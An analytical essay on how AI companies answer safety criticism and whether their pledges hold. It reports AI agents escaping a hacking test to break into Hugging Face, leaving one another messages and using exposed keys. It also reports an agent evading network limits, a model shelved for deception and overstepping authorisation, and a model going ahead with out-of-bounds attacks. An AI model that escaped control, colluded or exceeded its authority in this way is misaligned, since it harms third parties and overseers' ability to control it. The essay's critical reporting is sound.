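| September 2025: hunger strikes | Short statement from Google DeepMind, apparently nothing from Anthropic | During the strikes | General assurance, and silence |
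| July 2026: Hugging Face reports an attack | OpenAI says its models were responsible, and later publishes a full report | 5 days, then 41 days | Excuse and justification, then admission and promised changes |
| October 2026: dismissed researchers publish a letter | OpenAI denies retaliating | Next morning | Denial and countercharge |
| November 2026: "MisAnthropic" statement | Amodei writes about a related dispute | About a week | No direct reply |

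### The letter calling for a pause

In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter to all AI laboratories. The signatories asked them to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They quoted OpenAI's remark that developers might at some point need an independent review before training future systems, and wrote that that point had come.

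On 5 April OpenAI published a post called "Our approach to AI safety". The company wrote that it had spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it, and that it supported regulation. The post did not mention the letter, whose signatories wanted a pause before the next model.

OpenAI may have been answering Italy's data protection authority rather than changing the subject. On 31 March the authority had ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data through ChatGPT. It complained that OpenAI collected personal data without a legal basis, that the chatbot gave false information about people, and that nothing kept young children from using it. OpenAI's post had sections on privacy, factual accuracy and protecting children, which fit the regulator's complaints much better than the letter's.

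Altman replied to the signatories about a week later, at an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He said the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. The statement about GPT-5 addressed their demand more directly than anything in the post, although nobody outside the company could check it.

### The resignations of 2024 and the "right to warn"

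Jan Leike had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. On 17 May 2024, just after resigning, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. Altman replied the same day that Leike was right and the company had a lot more to do. The next day, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published a longer statement about how the company had raised awareness of AI's risks and prepared for safe deployment. They didn't say how much computing power the team had received, although a figure could have settled that part of the complaint.

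OpenAI handled another complaint that week differently. Vox had reported that departing employees were asked to promise never to criticise the company, and could lose shares they had already earned if they refused. Altman apologised and said he had not known about the provision on shares. Vox then published company documents that contained such a provision and bore his signature, though he may have signed them without reading it. Within about a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it was releasing them from the promise. This was a substantive reply, and they could verify it by reading their letters.

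On 4 June a group of current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, published an open letter at righttowarn.ai. They argued that insiders were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, and that confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking. OpenAI's spokesperson told Techopedia that the company was "proud of our track record" and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial.

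OpenAI answered some of the signatories' four requests better than others. They wanted companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism, and OpenAI had just done so. They also asked for an anonymous way to take concerns to the board. OpenAI mentioned an anonymous hotline and question sessions with the board, but did not say that concerns raised on the hotline would reach the directors. The company also said it had the culture of open criticism that the signatories wanted.

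Their last request was for freedom to raise concerns in public without retaliation. OpenAI replied that former employees should be able to criticise it, but not in ways that endangered the confidentiality of its technology, and warned that hostile countries might benefit from disclosures. That risk is real when someone publishes technical secrets, but much smaller when an employee says that a safety test was rushed. OpenAI did not explain how employees could tell which disclosures it would tolerate.

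The rest of the reply was mostly what Benoit calls bolstering. OpenAI repeated that it had spent more than six months on GPT-4 and pointed out that it had held back a tool for imitating voices and another for generating video. Both points were relevant to the charge that it rushed products to market. It also argued that 92% of the 500 largest American companies used its tools and would not do so if the models were unsafe. But a company that uses ChatGPT to draft emails learns very little about whether a future model could escape human control, one of the risks the signatories had named.

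### The Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. On 26 August his parents sued OpenAI, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged him. The same day, OpenAI published a post about how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. The post did not name the family but referred to recent "heartbreaking cases". The company said these cases had led it to write about the subject earlier than planned.

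In the post, OpenAI went beyond general regret and admitted that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could become less reliable as a conversation grew longer. Admitting this carried some risk for the company, because the family's lawyers were alleging the same weakness. OpenAI also said it would introduce parental controls, which it did at the end of September.

In court in November 2025, however, OpenAI denied causing Raine's death and argued that he had misused the product and broken its terms of use, which required minors to have a parent's permission. It also said ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

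A company can say without contradiction that a safeguard sometimes fails and that the failure did not cause a particular death. Even so, parents would have formed a very different idea of how OpenAI saw its responsibility from the August post alone than from the court filing alone. The legal risk of apologising partly explains the difference. OpenAI could publicly acknowledge a general weakness, but accepting blame for this death would have left it with little legal defence.

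### The hunger strikes

In early September 2025, Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco, demanding that the company stop trying to build ever more powerful AI. A few days later, Michael Trazzi began another outside Google DeepMind in London, where Denys Sheremet joined him. Trazzi wanted DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that the company would stop releasing frontier models if the other large developers agreed to stop too.

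Google DeepMind told reporters that safety had always been among its top priorities and that AI could improve billions of lives. It did not say whether it would accept Trazzi's condition, even though a conditional promise would have required nothing of it until its competitors agreed. Anthropic appears to have made no public reply. Trazzi stopped after about a week, on medical advice. Sheremet stopped after 16 days and Reichstadter after 30.

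Both companies waited for the protest to end. Declining to comment hurt the producer in the milk experiment, but everyone in that experiment had read the accusation. Far fewer people had heard of the three men sitting outside office buildings, and a detailed reply would have told more people why the men were there.

### OpenAI and the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test of their hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible, under a headline about the two companies partnering to address a security incident.

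OpenAI mixed several kinds of account in this post. It wrote that the models had been "hyperfocused" on solving the test, which puts much of the blame on them. It justified switching off their usual safeguards by saying it was testing how capable they were. It also listed changes it was making and offered Hugging Face access to its models for defence.

OpenAI added that its own security team had discovered the activity. That was true, but the alert that led to the discovery came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face, the victim, had gone public. A reader could easily have thought that OpenAI had found the problem first.

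#### A divided reception

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said in the same post that he was grateful for the collaboration. But Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, described the post in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* as "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". Heather Ceylan, the head of information security at the software company Box, thought the episode made both companies look too good, with OpenAI able to show off a frightening capability while appearing responsible.

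Johannes Klingebiel, a researcher at a German media laboratory, objected to the idea that the AI had gone rogue, because this idea let OpenAI blame the model instead of its own experiment. Blaming the model has the same weakness as Exxon's attempt to blame its captain, because OpenAI built the model, removed its safeguards and put it in a test environment it could escape.

Still, the post was more than an advertisement, because in it OpenAI volunteered that it had switched off the safeguards and acknowledged that it needed better monitoring. The critics' stronger point was that OpenAI left out when its staff first saw signs of trouble. Without knowing that, nobody could judge how careless the company had been.

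#### Pressure for detail

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, said the company should share "far more details" so that others could learn from the incident. John Schulman, one of its co-founders, asked for a detailed transcript and wanted to know how the agents had rationalised what they did. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, published a list of 13 points to investigate. Brockman avoided reporters' questions on 23 July, saying the investigation was still going on. The next day the company promised a technical report but gave no date, according to *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026).

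On 28 July OpenAI added seven bullet points to its post. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted them with the 23-page report Hugging Face had just published. The comparison is a little unfair, because Hugging Face had been investigating for longer and only needed to explain what had happened on its own systems. The bullet points also included the damaging news that OpenAI's models had used exposed passwords or keys to enter four accounts on other services during the attack, and a few more during other tests.

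The following day OpenAI named its outside reviewers. The security firm CrowdStrike was checking OpenAI's account of what the models had done, while Redwood Research and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, would assess the models' behaviour and publish their own findings. OpenAI had brought in the organisation whose chief scientist had just published the list of 13 points. This made the review more believable, just as a company gains more credibility from partnering with a confrontational environmental group than with a friendly one. But OpenAI chose the reviewers and controlled the records they needed.

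#### The August account

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, the same day as METR and Redwood Research's report. By then OpenAI had answered most of the questions people had asked in July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the company's findings.

| Question in July | Answer by 26 August |
|---|---|
| When did OpenAI realise that its models were responsible? | On 20 July, a day after the alert |
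| Which models took part? | Mainly an internal research model, with some help from GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Did the agents work together? | Yes, by leaving messages for one another in a shared software system |
| How did they rationalise it? | OpenAI quoted extracts from their written reasoning, including from agents that refused to take part |
| What failed inside the company? | A team saw warning signs in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related incident in July didn't know how serious they were |

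OpenAI also changed its account of the safeguards, which it had justified leaving off in July. In August it wrote that its current monitoring software would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in if it had been running. It called the behaviour well short of what it wanted and said that "this incident should never have occurred". This comes close to an apology, although OpenAI doesn't say sorry to Hugging Face in the post.

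OpenAI then promised several changes that an outsider with access could check. For example, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. It also paused some training.

Elsewhere in the post, OpenAI called the incident a warning shot "for us and for the world" and wrote that other companies' models would soon be as capable. That may well be true, but it encourages readers to see one company's failure as a problem for the whole industry. OpenAI's spokesman used a similar argument against California's lawsuit in November.

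#### Whether disclosure deserves credit

OpenAI can reasonably say that it gave its critics what they had asked for. It identified itself a day after making the connection, brought in outsiders and published a detailed account within six weeks. Critics soon used admissions in that account to argue that the company's oversight was weak. A company that only wanted good publicity would probably not have revealed that its staff had seen warning signs in May. If critics dismiss every disclosure as public relations, other developers will have less reason to be open.

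The critics can reply that Hugging Face had already made the attack public. Once the FBI and a large part of the industry were interested, OpenAI could not have expected to hide its role for long, so its openness is weak evidence of what it would do if nobody else knew. Its record in such cases is mixed. It kept the warning signs from May private until August, but it disclosed break-ins during other tests that the press had not reported.

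### The dismissed researchers

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Jasmine Wang and Tomek Korbak. The following week they published a letter to the company's leaders, saying the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns openly or to work with independent safety organisations. Balesni said OpenAI had fired them for putting safety before the company's short-term interests.

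OpenAI replied the next morning, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. It said an investigation had found that the three researchers had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information, and it denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. It also alleged "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what they had described in their letter.

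That last phrase implies that the researchers have left something out but doesn't specify what, so they can neither confirm nor rebut it in public without guessing what it refers to. OpenAI may have had good reasons to say no more, since employers often keep such investigations confidential and describing a leak can make it worse. Outsiders could judge the reply better if they knew whether OpenAI had also dismissed people who broke the same rules but had not criticised its safety work.

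OpenAI's denial also concerns its motive, while the researchers complained mainly about the effect on their colleagues. Even if OpenAI dismissed the researchers purely for mishandling information, other employees could still conclude that talking to outside experts was dangerous. OpenAI partly addressed this by saying that it tolerates mistakes made in good faith, that many of its researchers work with outside safety groups, and that it would let external assessors work inside the company. Publishing the rules would have helped more, because staff could then see what they were allowed to share. The "right to warn" signatories had worried about much the same uncertainty two years earlier.

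OpenAI agreed with the researchers that developers should keep frontier models monitorable, that is, designed so that people can still follow their reasoning and notice when something is wrong. The company said this needed a commitment from the whole industry, "including from OpenAI". Agreeing with part of the criticism made the reply seem more reasonable, but OpenAI did not say what it would do if its competitors refused to make that commitment.

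### Anthropic and the "MisAnthropic" statement

#### A resignation in September

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accused the company of "gambling with our lives". According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, Anthropic replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. It cited its tests for dangerous capabilities and its frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy.

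A comparison with the rest of the industry doesn't answer Coxon's charge, because if every developer is gambling, the most careful one is too. Citing the policy was also awkward, because in February Anthropic had removed its promise to pause on its own if its safeguards were inadequate.

That month the television journalist Anderson Cooper asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, more bluntly whether he really believed that AI could kill all humans. According to So8res (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Amodei turned to arguing that Coxon had not mainly been worried about Anthropic, a claim Coxon denied almost immediately. So8res is the online name of Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is a severe critic of all the frontier developers.

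#### The statement

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released a statement that concluded, "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". At least 80 prominent people had signed it, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). They wrote that Anthropic was racing to build the self-improving AI it warned about, and that it used "safety branding" to attract investors and staff while weakening its pledges and lobbying for rules that suited it.

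OpenAI had been responsible for the more serious known attack that summer, and one of the signatories, Thomas Wolf, was a co-founder of Hugging Face. In a preface to *The MisAnthropic Statement*, the organisers wrote that they had singled out Anthropic because, although its rivals were in the same race, it "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company". King and McDonnell saw this risk, that a company's responsible image can make it a target.

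The signatories had very different reasons for signing. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, notes that they included both safety researchers and accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. Dellinger (2026), in *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic*, thinks the wording was vague enough for almost anyone to accept, and that some signatures need a caveat. For example, Igor Babuschkin co-founded Anthropic's competitor xAI, and the accelerationist Guillaume Verdon was more worried about Anthropic imposing safety rules on others than about it breaking its own.

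The list may also leave out people who agreed. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said several safety groups had privately supported the statement but were afraid of losing relationships or funding. Nathan Lambert, an advocate of open models, found the statement too strong, even though he believes Anthropic seeks power.

#### What Anthropic answered

Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National and appears not to have answered the statement directly since. One innocent explanation is that its lawyers advised silence, because American securities law restricts what a company may say while selling shares to the public.

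About a week after the listing, Amodei published a long post on X, but he was responding to an Axios article and to the suggestion that he wanted people to "surrender human free will" to AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* reports that he called the suggestion absurd. He also accused unnamed AI executives of repeating slogans that AI is just a tool while making much the same products as everyone else. He did not discuss his own earlier remarks, such as his 2024 prediction that AI systems would be leaders giving orders to humans.

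The best way to find Anthropic's answer to the statement is therefore to compare each charge with what the company has said on the subject at other times.

| Charge | What Anthropic has said | How well it answers |
|---|---|---|
| It warns about self-improving AI but races to build it | Limits may be needed, and it would not expect Claude to build successive frontier models safely without people | Partly: Amodei did not say where the limit should be |
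| It quietly weakened its safety pledges | If it alone stopped, developers with weaker protections would set the pace | It gives a reason, which critics can dispute |
| It lobbied for rules that suit it | It supported California's SB 53 | Partly: the charge concerns other bills |

The signatory Max Tegmark told The National that Anthropic's leaders warned in public that self-improving AI could cause extinction, while boasting about such AI to investors in private. But Anthropic made the boast in its share filing, which anyone could read. According to Mint, the filing describes a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next. Anthropic was therefore open about both the danger and the commercial advantage, and the real dispute is whether a company that believes in the danger should pursue the advantage.

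Developers usually argue that AI will advance anyway and that it is better for careful companies to lead. So8res is unsure whether this can justify taking part in the race, but says that anyone who does has an even greater duty to try to change the circumstances that make it seem unavoidable. On that view, Anthropic's sincerity depends largely on how hard it pushes governments to slow everyone down.

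The word "quietly" in the charge about pledges does not fairly describe the change Anthropic made in February. The company published the new policy and its reasons, and its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told Time that the change was not a U-turn. "Quietly" better describes how a list of White House commitments disappeared from Anthropic's website in 2025, although the company said it was still keeping those commitments.

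Anthropic's lobbying record is mixed. The Center for AI Safety accuses it of resisting bills in California and New York and of privately wanting federal rules to override state ones. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026), a Brazilian report, points out that Anthropic proposed changes to SB 1047, an earlier California bill, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, without formally supporting it. A draft federal bill by Anthropic leaked in October. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz thought the draft was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

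Whether this amounts to safety-washing depends on what the audience thinks Anthropic is claiming. If the claim is only that Anthropic is more careful than its competitors, the signatories would have to compare it with OpenAI, Google and xAI to refute it, which they did not do. If investors and recruits take the claim to mean that Anthropic's work is safe, the company's own warnings contradict it. Mowshowitz observes that a company can be the best available option and still not be good enough, and much of the argument between Anthropic and its critics comes from judging it by different standards.

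### Counting the words

Few researchers have systematically studied how AI developers talk about safety over time. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, counted how often OpenAI used certain words in 424 articles it published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025.

| Word group | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | January to July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, safety | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |
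| Risk | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 |
| Responsible | 5 | 50 | 28 | 37 |
| Ethics | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 |

Only 16 of the 424 articles, or 3.8%, contained "ethics" or a related word, and 11 of those used it once. The article that used it most announced a new compliance officer whose previous job title had included the word. Of the 52 research articles OpenAI had tagged "Ethics & Safety", only seven used "ethics" in the text. "Ethics" or a related word was more common in OpenAI's research publications, appearing in 31 of 180.

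Wilfley and colleagues connect this with ethics-washing, in which a company uses ethics to improve its reputation without letting ethics constrain its decisions. They argue that developers prefer words such as "safety" and "trust" because words about justice would raise more disruptive questions. The counts show which vocabulary OpenAI prefers, but not whether it behaves well. An article about protecting children deals with an ethical problem even if it never uses the word, and a company could add the word to every page without changing its behaviour.

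The rise in uses of "safety" is also hard to interpret. It came in the year of the pause letter, but ChatGPT had also just become famous and OpenAI had much more to write about. The table gives total uses, so longer or more frequent articles would raise the numbers even if the company's emphasis stayed the same. The study compares whole years rather than the periods before and after a criticism, so it does not test how OpenAI responds to criticism.

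### Applying the boycott design to AI developers

A researcher could adapt McDonnell and King's method by counting AI developers' safety announcements before and after criticism on a known date, and comparing them with announcements from developers that nobody had criticised.

The main obstacle is the small number of companies. McDonnell and King had 221 pairs, whereas perhaps half a dozen companies develop frontier models, and they differ in size, products and openness. They also react to attacks on one another. The pause letter was addressed to all of them, so it left no unaffected company for comparison, and a developer that watched OpenAI's difficulties in July 2026 had good reason to publish about its own security.

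The attacks also came close together. OpenAI's first post about Hugging Face and the MisAnthropic statement were only 120 days apart, and the dismissed researchers' letter and lawsuits from nine states came between them. If a researcher counted announcements for six months before and after each event, as McDonnell and King did, the same announcement would often fall after one attack and before another. Model releases also make the counts harder to interpret, because developers publish safety documents with new models whether or not anyone has complained.

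Counting announcements over two weeks would reduce the overlap but leave very small numbers. Suppose a developer publishes an average of four safety announcements a fortnight, and usually between two and six. An increase of 58%, the size McDonnell and King estimated for boycotts, would bring the average to about 6.3, which is barely distinguishable from a busy fortnight. The researcher would need to combine data from many attacks to detect the increase.

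Studying what the replies contain would probably be more useful. Raters who didn't know the developer's name could read each complaint alongside the reply and record whether the developer addressed the specific charge, gave a fact outsiders could check, or admitted something damaging. OpenAI's posts of July and August 2026 would each count as one announcement in McDonnell and King's study, but raters would score them very differently.

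## Whether AI developers' safety promises change what they do

Readers can judge a developer's reply to criticism on the day it appears, but it may take years to find out whether the developer keeps a promise. The four questions for judging a reply still apply, though the one about what the developer gives up is harder to answer. A promise to stop training dangerous models, for example, requires no sacrifice until the developer is about to train one. Several developers have weakened promises of this sort. In 2026, however, OpenAI and Anthropic gave up training time, and OpenAI cancelled a product launch.

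### What companies could show for their White House commitments

In July 2023 seven developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, researching risks to society and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what all 16 companies had published by the end of 2024.

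The commitments were worded too loosely to score directly, so the researchers split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The commitment on risks to society, for instance, became four indicators, which covered whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances AI safety research, advances privacy and protects children. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its public documents showed that it had done what the text required, and 0 otherwise.

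OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3% (25 of the 30 indicators), and Apple scored lowest, with 13%. The average was 53%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven scored zero.

A score of zero doesn't mean that a company broke a commitment. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and a company that protects its model weights well has good reason not to describe how. Some of the companies that scored zero on protecting weights hardly develop models. A high score can also mislead. The researchers excluded press reports, leaks and outside analysis, so Jan Leike's complaint that his safety team at OpenAI had struggled to get computing power could not affect the company's score. And because each indicator is worth 0 or 1, one modest research project could earn the same score as the work of a large department.

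The audit also can't show whether the promises changed what companies did. OpenAI had spent months testing GPT-4 before it signed, so it earned some of its points for things it already did. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making such commitments, partly to show what they did differently.

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a new set of promises, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor could inspect what Wang and colleagues couldn't, such as how a company protects its model weights. But the accord is voluntary and has no legal force, and the public will learn little from the audits if the findings stay private.

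### Higher ratings and weaker promises

The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause, also has experts grade AI developers' safety practices. For its July 2026 report, seven researchers and governance specialists graded nine companies using public information and the companies' answers to a questionnaire, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. Four of the companies, including xAI, did not answer the questionnaire, which may have lowered their grades.

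The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave AI developers no grade higher than a B+ for sharing information and none higher than a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI at least as capable as people. Developers seem better at publishing documents about their models than at explaining how they would control much more powerful ones.

The leading companies' scores on the Future of Life Institute's safety index, where an A is worth 4, rose slightly over the year. Anthropic went from 2.64 to 2.66, OpenAI from 2.10 to 2.28 and Google DeepMind from 1.76 to 2.01, according to the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). But Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the index's reviewers found all three companies, along with Meta, had weakened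 or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. The overall score covers many practices, so a developer can raise it while promising less. The institute also changed its indicators between the two editions, so the small increases may not reflect real improvement.

The institute campaigns as well as rating companies. Its president, Max Tegmark, signed the "MisAnthropic" statement four months after the index ranked Anthropic first. That ranking makes it less likely that hostility to Anthropic decided the grades, but a company that rejects the institute's view of existential risk could reasonably object to being graded on it.

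### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up Leike's "superalignment" team, which he led with co-founder Ilya Sutskever, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. This was an unusually good promise to hold a company to, because it specified an amount and a period, and because computing power is the resource developers can least easily spare.

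People could still disagree about how much computing power OpenAI had promised. Suppose the company had secured 100 units by that July. A fifth of that is 20 units, or five a year over four years. If OpenAI was using 200 units a year by 2026, five would be only 2.5% of the total, but a researcher who had understood the promise as a fifth of all the company's computing power would have expected 40.

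OpenAI seems to have missed even the smaller target. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people, that the team never came close to 20% and that managers repeatedly refused its requests for more. OpenAI dissolved the team that month, after Sutskever and Leike left. The public evidence comes from people who had left or would not give their names, but several of them agreed with one another. OpenAI could have refuted them by publishing figures for what the team had used, but it did not.

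Anthropic has said that safety research took about 6% of its research computing power in a sample week. This statement is more useful than a promise in one respect, because it describes something that has already happened.

### Rewriting the framework

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework, its policy on testing for dangerous capabilities, in December 2023 and revised it in April 2025. The new version had two risk levels instead of four, which made it clearer what findings would oblige the company to add safeguards. It no longer covered mass persuasion. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, welcomed the update but complained that OpenAI had quietly dropped a requirement to test fine-tuned versions of its models, which are given extra training for a particular use.

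OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable ones. It said that it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the decision, and remain more protective than the competitor. These conditions are better than nothing, but if every developer adopted such a clause, the least careful one could free all the others to relax their safeguards.

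In August 2026 OpenAI reportedly closed its Preparedness team, which had worked on these assessments. The closure alone doesn't break the company's promises, because other staff can do the work. To judge whether it matters, outsiders would need to know who now runs the tests and whether those people can delay a release.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained a stronger promise, to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. The company removed it in February 2026, arguing that developers with weaker protections would set the pace of development if it paused alone. This argument has some merit, because a pause by the most careful company could make the industry as a whole less careful. But Anthropic also had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. The main change by 2026 was that models were getting closer to the point where keeping the promise would mean pausing. Anthropic could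 answer that it had expected other developers or governments to follow its example by then, and they hadn't.

Anthropic's chief executive has since made a vaguer commitment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Critics could at least compare Anthropic's safeguards with the standard published under its old policy, but to check this commitment they would have to know what Amodei believes. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds no explanation of how the company would discover that it was wrong.

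### OpenAI's pauses and the model it shelved

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in 2026. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, it put a two-week pause on training meant to prepare models for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around network restrictions and sent queries to an outside chatbot. Within days, OpenAI had paused training on its most capable models until it was confident it had better safeguards, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*.

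Activists had been asking OpenAI to pause since March 2023, but it did so only after its own agents had escaped, so the incidents explain the pauses better than the campaigns do. The incidents also gave OpenAI commercial and legal reasons to stop, since another break-in could have driven away customers and brought more lawsuits. The pauses may still have been sincere, because a company should stop after an accident whether it cares about safety or only about its profits.

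At the end of September, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to its flagship GPT-6 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the new model was less lazy but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised and telling them what it had done. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was also more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

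When British MPs later questioned OpenAI, its regional policy head, Tom Duff Gordon, cited the decision as evidence "that OpenAI takes safety really seriously", according to LBC's *OpenAI 'not racing to the bottom' on AI safety, MPs told*. He has a point, because OpenAI gave up a product launch, the reason it gave was embarrassing, and anyone can check that the model did not go on sale.

But the model was also a faulty product. A business that lets an AI agent work on its files wants the agent to follow its instructions and report honestly afterwards, so a purely commercial company might have held the model back too. The decision shows that OpenAI has a minimum standard, but nobody outside the company can tell how high it is, how bad the results were or how close they came to passing, because OpenAI ran the tests itself.

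Shelving the new model also did not solve the problem with the existing one. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, the UK AI Security Institute tested it in simulated hacking exercises without OpenAI's usual safeguards. Astra completed an unauthorised attack on software suppliers in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra sometimes recognised that an action was out of bounds and went ahead anyway. The institute cautioned that the model may have behaved differently because it realised the exercise was simulated. Duff Gordon's example would have been more persuasive if he had also explained why the model OpenAI released had met the standard.

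### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted the time to protect its model weights and improve alignment, which is how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. If the improvements aren't good enough in January, it plans to wait longer, according to Mynavi News' Japanese report *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Smaller research projects continue in the meantime.

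Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

#### What prompted it

The "MisAnthropic" statement can't have caused the delay, which came 12 days after it, because Anthropic had disclosed the decision three weeks before the statement. In the share filing it published on 26 October, Anthropic told investors that it had recently chosen to postpone training a new base model for more than a month, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a programmer's blog post, points out.

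Earlier criticism, such as Jacob Coxon's in September, may have contributed. Amodei had also called on the whole industry to slow down that month, so carrying on as before would have been awkward for Anthropic. Anthropic also had a commercial reason, since the model weights are among its most valuable property and it benefits from making them harder to steal even if nobody else does. This is less true of the work on alignment.

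#### What it cost

Amodei calls a six-week delay substantial because the leading American developers are often only a few months apart. If Anthropic was three months ahead, the delay would use up nearly half its lead. The loss would be smaller if its competitors had also slowed down, as OpenAI did when it paused training in September.

Anthropic kept selling new products in the meantime. It released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and updated its most powerful models, Fable and Mythos, ten days before its shares began trading. But it held back the general release of some newer models until it had better filters against misuse. Its shares rose by about 7% on the morning of the announcement, but index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

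In April Anthropic chose to limit its Mythos model to a few trusted organisations because of the model's hacking ability. In June the American government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, which can't count as a sacrifice because the company didn't choose it.

#### Who can check it

No outsider saw the original November date, and outsiders may not see training begin in January. The share filing gives some assurance, because a false statement there could make Anthropic liable to investors. *Same Song, New Ticker* is very suspicious of the company but accepts for this reason that it postponed something.

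A second measure is harder to check. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei presents this as an experiment and wants a law requiring every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's wait is less than a quarter of the shortest he proposes. Safety and security research is exempt, which is sensible, but research on why a model makes mistakes could improve either safety or capabilities, and for now Anthropic decides how to classify it.

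Anthropic promised in September to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI made the same promise. Such evaluators could check both the delay and the 14-day wait. The non-profit METR had already started working inside Anthropic in August, and continued until October. Anthropic then removed from METR's published report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz thinks neither company is giving evaluators the full access it promised, because both have trade secrets to protect. Protecting trade secrets is a real difficulty, but the companies could have foreseen it when they worded their promises.

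### What Anthropic asked Congress for

In May 2025 Anthropic lobbied against a federal bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI, which angered White House officials, according to *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025). *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the company told Congress not to override state laws without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks. Taking a position that the government in power dislikes is stronger evidence of commitment than issuing a press release in favour of regulation.

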